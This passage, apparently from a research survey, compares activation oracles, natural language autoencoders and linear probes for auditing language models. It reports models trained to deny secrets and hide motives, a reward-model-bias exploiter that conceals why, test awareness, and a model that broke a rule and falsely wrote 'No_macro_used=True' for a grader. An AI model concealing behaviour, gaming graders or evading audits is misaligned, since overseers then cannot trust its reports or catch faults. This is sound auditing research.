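An auditor may also want to know about states that arise in ordinary use, such as confusion. Jakkli and colleagues used 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete and an incomplete version, to test whether the oracle could detect confusion. One complete problem gave a swimming pool's length and width, while its incomplete version gave only the area. The model was visibly confused by the incomplete problems. The researchers collected 54 neutral phrases from its reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", and inserted them into its reasoning about the incomplete problems. They then gave the oracle the activations from these phrases and asked whether the model was missing information.

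| Problem | Phrase the oracle read | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete problem | 57% |

When the phrases were identical, the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases, whether or not the problem was complete. It never correctly identified what was missing. The higher figure in the middle row suggests that it was responding to the wording. Alternatively, the activations at these neutral phrases may have contained little trace of the confusion. A probe trained to separate the two conditions could help distinguish these explanations. Bersia and Gaintseva found that information a linear probe can read may not reach an oracle's answer, so an oracle's failure to report something doesn't show that the activations lack it.

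In another test, Jakkli and colleagues changed the reasoning before a point where the model reconsidered, but kept the tokens that the oracle read the same. For example, the model originally checked 17 × 23 with an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked only the last digit. The oracle updated its explanation correctly in 8 of 15 cases, each time by repeating a keyword from just before the tokens it read. So it did use the activations, since those tokens had not changed, but it recovered earlier text from them.

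The oracle did better when it could choose from four possible reasons for the model's change of direction. It was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a language model that saw only the same few tokens. With 15 questions, that is a difference of three answers, and a language model with the whole transcript might have matched the oracle.

Bauer and colleagues addressed these weaknesses by changing their oracle's training data. They had a language model split a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but could plausibly be answered from its activations. The resulting oracle did significantly better on a test that presents identical tokens from different contexts. The new questions and other training changes together raised its score for specific answers from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is chance.

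Users can also ask an oracle the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least 8 of 10 answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3 percent, but only 19.4 percent of the cases remained. Checking for agreement doesn't catch errors that an oracle makes consistently, as when Jakkli and colleagues' oracle repeatedly predicted "the number 10" for arithmetic problems, whatever the correct answer was.

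### False statements in NLA descriptions

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) also make many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to split descriptions from the Opus 4.6 NLA into claims and check each against the text. Claims about the theme were true 64 percent of the time, claims that named a person or other entity 28 percent, and claims about specific details 24 percent. False claims were usually related to the text. When describing a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA named a real chronicle that the passage did not mention.

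The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims recurring at several tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore advise reading descriptions for recurring themes. A recurring claim can still be false, because neighbouring activations have much in common and could lead the verbalizer to repeat the same mistake.

They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results varied too much to reliably check any single claim. All these tests concern statements about the text, which a reader can verify. An auditor is more interested in statements about what the model believes or intends, and nobody has measured how often those are false.

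Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four released NLAs for open models and found that 76 to 93 percent of the claims in their descriptions either contradicted the text or had no support in it. This figure overstates the share of false claims, because a true claim about the model's thinking would also count as unsupported. The descriptions were still informative. A language model that saw only the description answered 79 to 86 percent of classification questions about the text correctly and picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

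### Reconstruction as evidence of truth

Lek and colleagues' results show that a description can carry useful information in sentences that are mostly unsupported. NLA training allows this because it rewards only reconstruction. Suppose true descriptions z let the reconstructor AR recover activations well. Now replace each description with a false one by a fixed one-to-one rule π, so that the verbalizer always describes texts about dogs as texts about trains. A new reconstructor, AR′, that first reverses the rule does equally well:

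AR′(π(z)) = AR(π⁻¹(π(z))) = AR(z).

Reconstruction error is the same for true descriptions and consistently false ones, so it can't favor the true ones. In practice, true descriptions are more likely because both models can already use English, they start from roughly accurate descriptions, and training penalises drifting far from that start.

Lek and colleagues cite an experiment that tested how much the warm start matters. The researchers who ran it trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one with the usual warm start and one with a warm start for which they told Claude to make every statement false. They then counted how many of each NLA's claims about the text were accurate.

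| Warm start | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims afterwards | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual descriptions | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Deliberately false descriptions | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The NLA that started from false descriptions ended up with nearly the same reconstruction accuracy, even though 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA less truthful. A high FVE is therefore evidence that descriptions distinguish one activation from another, but very weak evidence that any particular sentence is true.

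Two things probably explain the false NLA's success. Claude's made-up descriptions nearly always quoted the last token correctly, and an NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each description, which was about the last token, still reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way, as in the example of dogs and trains. Training does remove material that doesn't vary. When the researchers added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every starting description, it disappeared within the first 12 percent of reinforcement learning. The study used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, and even its ordinary NLA was much less accurate than Anthropic's, so the effect may be weaker in large models.

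*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the same point philosophically. A sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly, much as a nickname can pick out a person without describing them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a description separately instead of accepting good reconstruction as proof that the whole description is correct.

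Researchers disagree about whether training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly constant in the Claude NLAs. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. An index combining the two correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96.

Lek and colleagues also show that true information can go unrewarded. For activations of length 1, the lowest average error that a reconstructor can achieve from a description z is

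2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the mean of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The mean is zero, so the lowest error is 2. A description that correctly rules out up and down leaves left and right, whose mean is also zero, and the error stays at 2. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and asks it to remove the noise, so ruling out two directions now helps. In tests on three models, this kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth of unsupported claims.

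*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found further evidence that reconstruction and usefulness can diverge. All its measures of an NLA for Qwen3-8B improved during the first 100 of 500 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and which technique the model had used in an unwritten calculation. Other abilities, such as naming a secret word, improved for most of the training. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that details that help reconstruction more replace details useful to an auditor. Quoting the text is one way to help reconstruction, since a reconstructor trained on just the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64.

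They also tried to reward accuracy directly. For 50 extra training steps, a language model checked each description against the text and likely continuations, rewarding correct claims and penalising false ones. This substantially reduced false claims, with little downside except that the NLA became somewhat less sensitive to concepts the researchers had added to the activations. When they used the reward throughout training, the NLA instead learned to write vaguely.

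The accuracy reward has no effect on claims that the judge can't check, including those about the model's inner state. Lek and colleagues also warn that supervision from the text would bias descriptions away from what the activations alone contain. So the reward makes descriptions more accurate about the text, which an auditor already has, but may not make them more accurate about the model.

Interventions are better evidence about the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt indicating that even numbers earned a reward, and a user request for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the edit, as they had with the rabbit rhyme. This produced more odd answers than a random change of the same kind. The result is evidence that the description was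 right about the reward, although the original behavior was fragile and did not appear in Anthropic's public service.

### What descriptions add for a reader who has the text

Bazzani and Mossing also found evidence that NLAs convey more than their target model can report from the text. They chose three facts about an author that could help a model predict the next word but that it may never have learned to state: a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed documents that gave the answer away. Qwen3-8B then guessed each fact, once from the document and once from NLA descriptions of a few randomly chosen activations. It was more accurate with the descriptions under almost all of the 32 wordings of the question.

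If the verbalizer had only recovered the text from the activations, Qwen should have done at least as well with the text itself. But the verbalizer's warm start also taught it to describe features such as genre and style, which may have helped. Comparing the verbalizer with a copy of Qwen trained to write the same kind of descriptions from text would separate the two explanations.

Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it read only the documents, so anyone monitoring a small model could get these facts by giving the transcript to a larger one. This wouldn't work for the most capable model, so descriptions could matter more there. But the experiment doesn't test whether such a model also has knowledge it can't report.

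*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, mentioned earlier, in which tools that read activations didn't help agents predict the effects of prompt edits. The researchers looked for surprising behavior in models' answers to mostly ordinary user prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in 1 of 30 after they renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

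They used thousands of such experiments to make claims that a particular edit would change a particular behavior. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by 15 points or less. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability of each claim, with or without an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of these tools improved its predictions for Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The tools didn't improve predictions by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings, but this didn't improve the results.

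The tools' output sometimes helped Opus 4.8 and sometimes misled it, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The output usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never a causal link between them. A language model found the link stated explicitly in the NLA's output for only 0.6 percent of the true claims. SAEs failed as well, so the problem isn't specific to tools that write English. The study did not test whether a trained linear probe could do better.

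Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about how a model would respond to a different prompt. But when Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models on the results of these experiments, the models became substantially better at predicting how new edits would change their own behavior, including on prompts from a different source. The models were given the transcript and a question about it, and used no tool for interpreting activations.

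## Finding problems that nobody has named in advance

An auditor with only a vague suspicion can't train a linear probe but can still use a verbalizer. Several groups have tested how much verbalizers find in this situation, comparing them with other interpretability tools and with black-box methods, which use only a model's input and output text. Verbalizers have often done well against the other interpretability tools, but black-box methods have been harder to beat.

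### Secrets that a model denies having

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One plays Taboo with a secret word. Another follows an extra instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, but won't reveal what the instruction means. The third gives advice suited to a man or to a woman while denying that it knows the user's gender. The researchers showed each tool's output to a small language model, the auditor, and asked it to guess the secret.

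| Secret | What the auditor already knew | Allowed answers |
|---|---|---|
| A word | The model has a secret word | Any word, one guess |
| An instruction | The model follows an encoded instruction | Any instruction, five guesses |
| The user's gender | The model knows the user's gender | Male or female, one guess |

The auditor always knew what kind of secret to look for, so these tests are easier than searching for a wholly unknown problem.

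Karvonen and colleagues tried their activation oracle on the same kinds of model. They prompted each model to reveal its secret, which it refused to do, and asked the oracle one direct question about the resulting activations, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. For the hidden instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. The oracle also identified the user's gender more accurately than the earlier tools, at 97 percent. It was also simpler to use, because the earlier methods used pipelines of up to four steps that researchers had tuned by hand for each secret.

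Some of the oracle's lead may be unrelated to how well it reads activations. The oracle answered directly, while the earlier tools passed their evidence to an auditor model with only 4 billion parameters (8 billion for the instruction), which may have missed clues. The 21 and 4 percent may also come from partly different models, since Cywiński and colleagues describe training models on three secret words and Karvonen and colleagues describe 20.

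Black-box methods did better than the earlier interpretability tools. Cywiński and colleagues got their best results on all three secrets with prefilling, writing the start of a message, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue it. A variant has the model write the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. The oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secrets and did worse on the third.

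Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could discover that a model had been trained on harmful advice. They fine-tuned six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. The oracle received the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on an unrelated prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An agent based on GPT-5 read ten of the oracle's answers and guessed what the fine-tuning was about, and a grader scored the guess from 1 to 5.

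The agent averaged 2 with both the oracle and the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), an established tool that reads the same differences in several ways. Black-box questioning did slightly worse. A score of 2 means the guess named the rough topic, such as medicine, but not that the advice was bad. Karvonen and colleagues consider this close to the maximum, because only one of the six models behaved badly outside its own topic. But a guess earns a 3 if it names the topic and hints that something is wrong with it, and the bad advice itself could have revealed both.

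### What a linear probe could have done

A probe couldn't enter the secret-word test as designed because it has no way to produce a word that isn't among its labels. With a list of candidates, it could. An auditor with 20 candidate words could tell the original model to play Taboo with each word in turn and store the activations, so the labels would cost almost nothing. A linear probe with 20 outputs would learn weights w_k and an offset b_k for each word and choose the word with the highest

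w_k·h + b_k.

The auditor would then apply the probe to the suspect model. Random guessing would be right 5 percent of the time. The probe's accuracy would be comparable with the oracle's 21 percent only if the oracle chose from the same list. This test would avoid a weakness in Bersia and Gaintseva's near-perfect probes, which may have identified the fine-tuned copy instead of its word.

The hidden instructions are harder to list. They came in three broad kinds, which set the reply's language, structure or syntax. A probe could learn to tell these kinds apart, or to recognise which of ten languages an instruction specifies, but it could not learn to report an instruction unlike any in its training data.

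The gender test, however, has only two possible answers, so a probe could have been tested on it without modification. The oracle's training data included 48,000 labelled examples about whether a text describes a man or a woman. A probe trained on those examples would have been a natural comparison, and its result would show whether the oracle's 97 percent required a language model.

### An auditing game with a hidden motive

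Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent the harder task of finding the root cause of a model's strange behavior. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had designed for this kind of test. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. According to the study, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

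An auditor can notice the chocolate fairly easily, but to succeed it must establish that the target model has learned that its habits exploit documented errors in reward models. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, use an SAE or search the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the auditor's reports with a rubric that two researchers had adjusted until its results matched their own judgments of 22 reports.

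How much a natural language autoencoder (NLA) helped an agent depended on what else the agent could use. Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents that couldn't search the training data succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA |
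|---|---|
| None | Success rose from under 3 percent to 12–15 percent |
| All of it | Success rose |
| Only the pretraining data, which held the invented documents | No benefit |

In the last condition, the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. When it could also search the data from later training, it mostly looked there and did worse. SAEs didn't reliably help in any condition.

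Even with the NLA, at least 85 percent of the audits without training data failed. Repeating them would help. If each run succeeds independently with probability 0.13, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75.

But the auditor would then have ten reports and would need some other way to tell which was right.

The researchers also chose which layer to train the NLA on using knowledge that a real auditor wouldn't have. Earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias at that layer. An NLA for a later layer often mentioned the target's specific preferences but never connected them with reward models. The researchers also started the NLA's training from the target itself, which had already learned the contents of the invented documents, though a real auditor could do the same with a suspect model. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect a habit it had already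 seen with the motive behind it, and didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found.

### Faults in real models

The best evidence that NLAs can find unnamed problems comes from a fault nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian at tokens before the user's word "vodka", which had seemed a likely trigger. The model still replied in Russian after Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne".

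They then counted the languages mentioned in the descriptions of five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to have inferred that the user was a native speaker of that language. This pattern suggested that someone had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers looked for such examples and found them.

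Finding these training examples supports the explanation, but proving it would require retraining the model without them. There was also no comparison group, and a researcher without an NLA might have checked the languages in the training data anyway because the replies were in the wrong language. The case shows that an NLA can lead to a correct and specific hypothesis, but not how much time it saves.

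In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on its own result. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to an output, supported this account. The researchers also concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. This conclusion rests solely on the descriptions, which mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer.

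### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

Awareness of being tested already has a name, so looking for it is a detection task, but there are no labels for cases where the model doesn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, generated an NLA description for each token, and had a language model judge whether each description referred to a test. They flagged a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97 percent. This shows that the language model classified the descriptions much as people do, but it doesn't show that the descriptions were true.

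To check the descriptions, the researchers changed how likely the model was to think it was being tested:

- They compared 16 evaluations with real use. The NLA flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.
- They steered the model with a direction computed from a prompt saying that a test was under way and a matching prompt that didn't. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness raised the share of flagged transcripts and steering away from it lowered the share.
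- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. One chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences could be noise.

The next table gives the rates for two of the evaluations and for real use. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of programming problems, and the destructive-coding test checks whether a model does things like deleting important files.

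| Transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 26% |
| Destructive-coding test | 16% |
| Internal programming sessions with Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary claude.ai use | Under 1% |

Both of the flagged Claude Code sessions were conversations about designing evaluations. The percentages are useful for comparing sets of transcripts, but, as the researchers acknowledge, they don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test. They also depend on how many tokens the NLA reads. If it reads 50 tokens per transcript and each description independently has a probability q of mentioning a test, the share of flagged transcripts is 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰. A share of 26 percent then corresponds to a q of 0.6 percent, and reading 200 tokens would raise the share to 70 percent.

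Two of the three manipulations also changed the text. A language model without access to activations might classify an exam question as a test and the rewritten version as not a test, so text inversion could explain much of the result. Steering avoids this problem, but the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have described what they had added. On a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the model's own words revealed awareness more often than the NLA did.

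Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that linear probes might also pass these checks. Their steering direction, which came from a pair of contrasting prompts, could have served as a difference-in-means probe. Donnelly and colleagues did compare the two kinds of tool on this property, and found neither the probes nor the activation oracle reliable.

### An agent with a choice of tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on a much wider range of hidden behaviors. They trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or writing code that only pretends to solve an impossible problem. Half of the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. They then trained each model not to reveal its behavior, using one of two methods.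 One method used only responses that kept the behavior hidden, while the tougher method, called KTO, also penalized responses that revealed it.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess described the hidden behavior. The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The table shows how that rate changed when the agent also had one of five white-box tools, which read or modify activations: an activation oracle, an SAE, the logit lens and two kinds of steering.

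| How the model learned its behavior | Training against confession | Average change from white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Standard | Up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Standard | Less than 1 point |
| Invented documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

Across all 56 models, white-box tools gave the agent almost no advantage on average. That average includes a steering method meant to make the model honest, which cut the success rate to 22.3 percent, so the other four tools must average about 3 percentage points above ordinary conversation. The oracle, one of the two strongest tools, helped the agent find a hidden bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs on the easiest group of models, compared with 1 of 16 for conversation alone.

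Black-box tools could do that too, and they did much better overall. With the best one, a second language model wrote up to 100 openings of texts, the target continued each of them, and the agent received all the results. This raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. Similar tools for prefilling replies and for writing the user's messages reached 51.6 and 53.2 percent. Most of the improvement came on models trained on invented documents. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

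Sheshadri and colleagues found that good evidence often didn't help the agent. In one case, a model cheated on programming tests and SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tried the kind of problem that triggered the cheating. In other cases the agent rarely used a tool, or followed false leads from a noisy one. A stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence.

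The oracle also answered only one fixed question about 50 fixed prompts. The agent received these answers and couldn't ask anything else, which removed the main advantage of a tool that answers questions. NLAs had not yet been published. The results are therefore strong evidence that an auditor should try black-box tools first, but weaker evidence about how much a verbalizer could contribute if the agent could question it freely.

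### Comparing a model with its original

If an auditor has both a suspect model and the model it came from, a verbalizer can describe the difference between their activations on the same text,

Δ = h_tuned − h_original.

Much of what the two activations share, including information about the text, cancels out, so what remains should mostly reflect the fine-tuning. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the released NLAs can describe these differences, even though they were not trained on them.

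The researchers first checked whether an NLA still works on a fine-tuned copy of its model. On lightly fine-tuned copies of three of the four models, reconstruction was at most slightly worse than before. On Taboo-playing copies of Llama-3.3-70B, the fraction of variance explained fell by an average of 0.31 on prompts about the game. On a version of Qwen trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, it fell so far that the researchers considered the NLA unusable. An auditor can therefore probably reuse an NLA after light fine-tuning but may need a new one after heavy retraining.

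For most of the Taboo copies, the NLAs recovered the secret word from the differences, even though the prompts were unrelated to the game. The word appeared most reliably at tokens before the user's message, where the activations are the same whatever the user asks. This is convenient for an auditor, but also another sign that narrow fine-tuning makes a model unusually easy to interpret.

The researchers also compared several tools on three models fine-tuned on harmful advice. They used the same 1-to-5 scale as Karvonen and colleagues and averaged five runs.

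| Harmful advice about | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Black-box agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Medicine | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

Both verbalizers beat the black-box agent, but that agent could send only five prompts to each model, far fewer than the best tools in AuditBench. ADL, which needs no training, outperformed both verbalizers on average. The NLA's descriptions usually began with the genre and format of a text and mentioned the harmful topic only in passing, so the agent that read them often mistook the format for the main finding.

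Blasi Núñez and colleagues improved the NLAs by training them on activation differences and adding a reward for naming the secret word. On seven words held out of this training, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent for a Qwen model, but only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent for a Gemma model. The training also made the NLAs less general, because the reward specifies what kind of thing to look for. The Qwen model's NLA became less likely to mention that the model was concealing something.

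### Choosing which tokens to read

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use an NLA to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, because each description takes hundreds of tokens to write. To look for an approach that takes less compute, Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions, one for every token in four collections of transcripts. They then had a language model judge whether each description mentioned the threat in question, such as an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a document.

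They tried to predict which tokens would have relevant descriptions. Thirteen measurements of the model's computation, such as its uncertainty about the next word, were less useful than a logistic regression that used only each token's position in the conversation and whose message it belonged to. The next table counts a search as successful if it produced at least one relevant description, and shows the success rate from reading 5 percent of the tokens as a share of the rate from reading all of them.

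| Transcripts | Tokens chosen by conversation structure | Tokens chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in documents | 99.5% | 76.1% |
| Taboo models | 95.8% | 59.4% |
| Attempts to hijack a model that guards an access code | 100% | 100% |

On a fourth collection, of lies and honest statements, the structural method retained 81.3 percent. Reading descriptions for 5 percent of the tokens in a 260-token transcript means reading 13 descriptions, or about 1,700 tokens of output instead of 34,000.

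These savings depend on knowing the threat. The regression learned from descriptions that a judge had labelled as relevant to the threat, and the best tokens to read differed between threats. An auditor with no particular threat in mind has no such labels. One relevant description may also be too little evidence, because NLAs make so many false statements. When Torrielli and colleagues required three relevant descriptions, the 95.8 percent for the Taboo models fell to 56.8 percent.

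### Proposing with a verbalizer, confirming with a probe

Verbalizers and probes have complementary strengths, so they could be used together. People could use a verbalizer on a small number of transcripts to identify a possible problem. They could then collect labelled examples and train a probe on them, both to check the idea and to monitor for the problem with little compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the first half of this workflow, using NLAs to generate hypotheses and other methods to validate them.

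The illustration below starts from a real observation. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros, and wrote "No_macro_used=True" in its script. NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's output never mentioned. The rest of the illustration is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented.

1. **Propose.** The auditors read descriptions from other suspicious transcripts and find that the idea of misleading a grader recurs. They write down a hypothesis, that the model falsely claims to have followed a rule when it expects someone to grade the claim.
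2. **Label.** They give the model 3,000 programming tasks, each with a rule that a program can check. In 300 replies the model breaks the rule and claims to have followed it, and in 1,500 it follows the rule and truthfully says so. The labels come from the program, so the NLA's mistakes can't affect them.
3. **Train and test.** They train a linear probe to separate false claims from true ones, then test it on kinds of rule that were not in its training data. They also give the test transcripts to a language model without activations. If it does equally well, the probe's only advantage is its lower cost.
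4. **Check the motive.** A successful probe shows that the activations distinguish false claims from true ones, but not that the model is thinking of a grader. The auditors therefore tell the model that nobody will grade its work. If the false claims are just as common, that part of the hypothesis is probably wrong.
5. **Monitor.** They run the probe on 100,000 new replies, of which 1,000 contain false claims. At a false positive rate of 1 percent it catches 70 percent of them, so it flags 700 false claims and 990 harmless replies. The auditors use the NLA on those 1,690 replies only, and may notice another problem there.

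Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this whole process. Researchers have tested whether verbalizers suggest the right problem and, separately, whether probes detect problems that somebody has already named. Yoo and Skapars came closest to combining the two. They used written descriptions to choose the directions for a deception probe, but they had named deception at the start.

The first step probably limits the process most. If an NLA leads to the right hypothesis in 13 percent of audits and the later steps succeed 90 percent of the time, the whole process succeeds in about 12 percent of audits. Improving the probe could add only about one percentage point. The AuditBench results suggest that many prompts written by a second language model would often be a better source of hypotheses than a verbalizer.

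A verbalizer might eventually help with the second step too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest training an NLA's text-to-activation component to produce probes from written descriptions. An auditor could then describe a suspected problem and immediately get a linear probe for it, needing labelled examples only to test the probe.

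## What a fair comparison has to control

The choice of linear probes can change which tool wins. In the section-sign study of test awareness, Donnelly and colleagues tried ten probes. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661, just ahead of the activation oracle's 0.632. Four of the others were built from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that tells the model it is talking to a real user and one that mentions an evaluator. Their medians ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, so a researcher who had tried just those four would have reported a win for the oracle.

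### Labels on each side

Comparing a probe trained on 1,000 labelled examples with an oracle that is asked a single question is useful to someone who already has the labels. But it is weak evidence about which tool extracts more from an activation, because an oracle can use labels too. Ten examples are enough to choose between a few wordings of a question and set a rough threshold, and several hundred may be enough to fine-tune the oracle.

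"No labels" also needs a definition. The oracle may have been trained on labelled data for the same property, as it was for gender. And a probe doesn't always need real examples. For AxBench, Wu and colleagues started with only a written description of each concept and had a language model write the training texts. A probe trained this way is a natural comparison for an oracle whose question comes from the same description.

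Researchers should count positive and negative examples separately, because misbehavior is usually much rarer than ordinary behavior. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or many more (1,750 for detecting spam and 340 for detecting dishonest answers). For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, they made almost no difference. A test that limits a probe to five positives and five negatives therefore understates what an operator with five positives and many negatives could achieve. But the benefit may not carry over to new data. When the spam probes moved from emails to text messages, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1 percent false positive rate by 3 percentage points.

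### Tuning and selection

The methods being compared often get different amounts of tuning. Ivanova and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each kind of probe but only several prompts for GPT-5.2, and they don't expect to have found the best one. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* sets a better example. It retrained the earlier verbalizers on its own data, tested each at every candidate layer, and used validation data to choose the best layer.

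Choosing the best version of a method by its score on the test data inflates that score, much as scoring the probe on its own training examples did in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. If 18 equally good versions have independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest-scoring one will score about 0.055 too high on average.

A control should be able to use its own best wording and layer, just as the oracle does. Donnelly and colleagues ran a control with the oracle's adapter switched off. When it had to use the oracle's best wording and layer, its median AUROC was only 0.362, which would have made the oracle's training seem to add 0.27. That gain fell to 0.05 once the control could use its own best wording and layer.

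### Layers, tokens and the form of the answer

The table shows how much one setting can change a result. The last row is for a linear probe, and the others are for oracles.

| What changed | Task | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer, from halfway to three-quarters of the way through the model | Naming a secret word, Qwen3.6-27B | 6% | 41% |
| Number of activations, from 1 to 50 | Explaining why Qwen3-8B is about to reconsider | 1.26 out of 5 | 2.10 out of 5 |
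| Answer, from free text to a choice of 20 words | Naming a secret word, Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Token, from just before the reasoning to its start | Predicting the section sign on ordinary conversations | AUROC 0.794 | AUROC 0.640 |

The number of activations can reverse a conclusion. Bauer and colleagues compared the oracle's backtracking scores with those of Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text. The oracle did worse than this baseline with one activation, about equally well with 20, and better with 50. More activations also make text inversion easier, so a study that varies their number needs a text-only baseline for each result.

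The best layer for a probe may not be the best for an oracle, so researchers can run two tests. The first gives every tool the same layer and tokens, which shows which tool makes better use of a fixed input. In the second, researchers choose from all the layers and tokens for each tool, which shows how well it can do in practice. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran neither test, because the oracle read 64 layers and the main probe read six.

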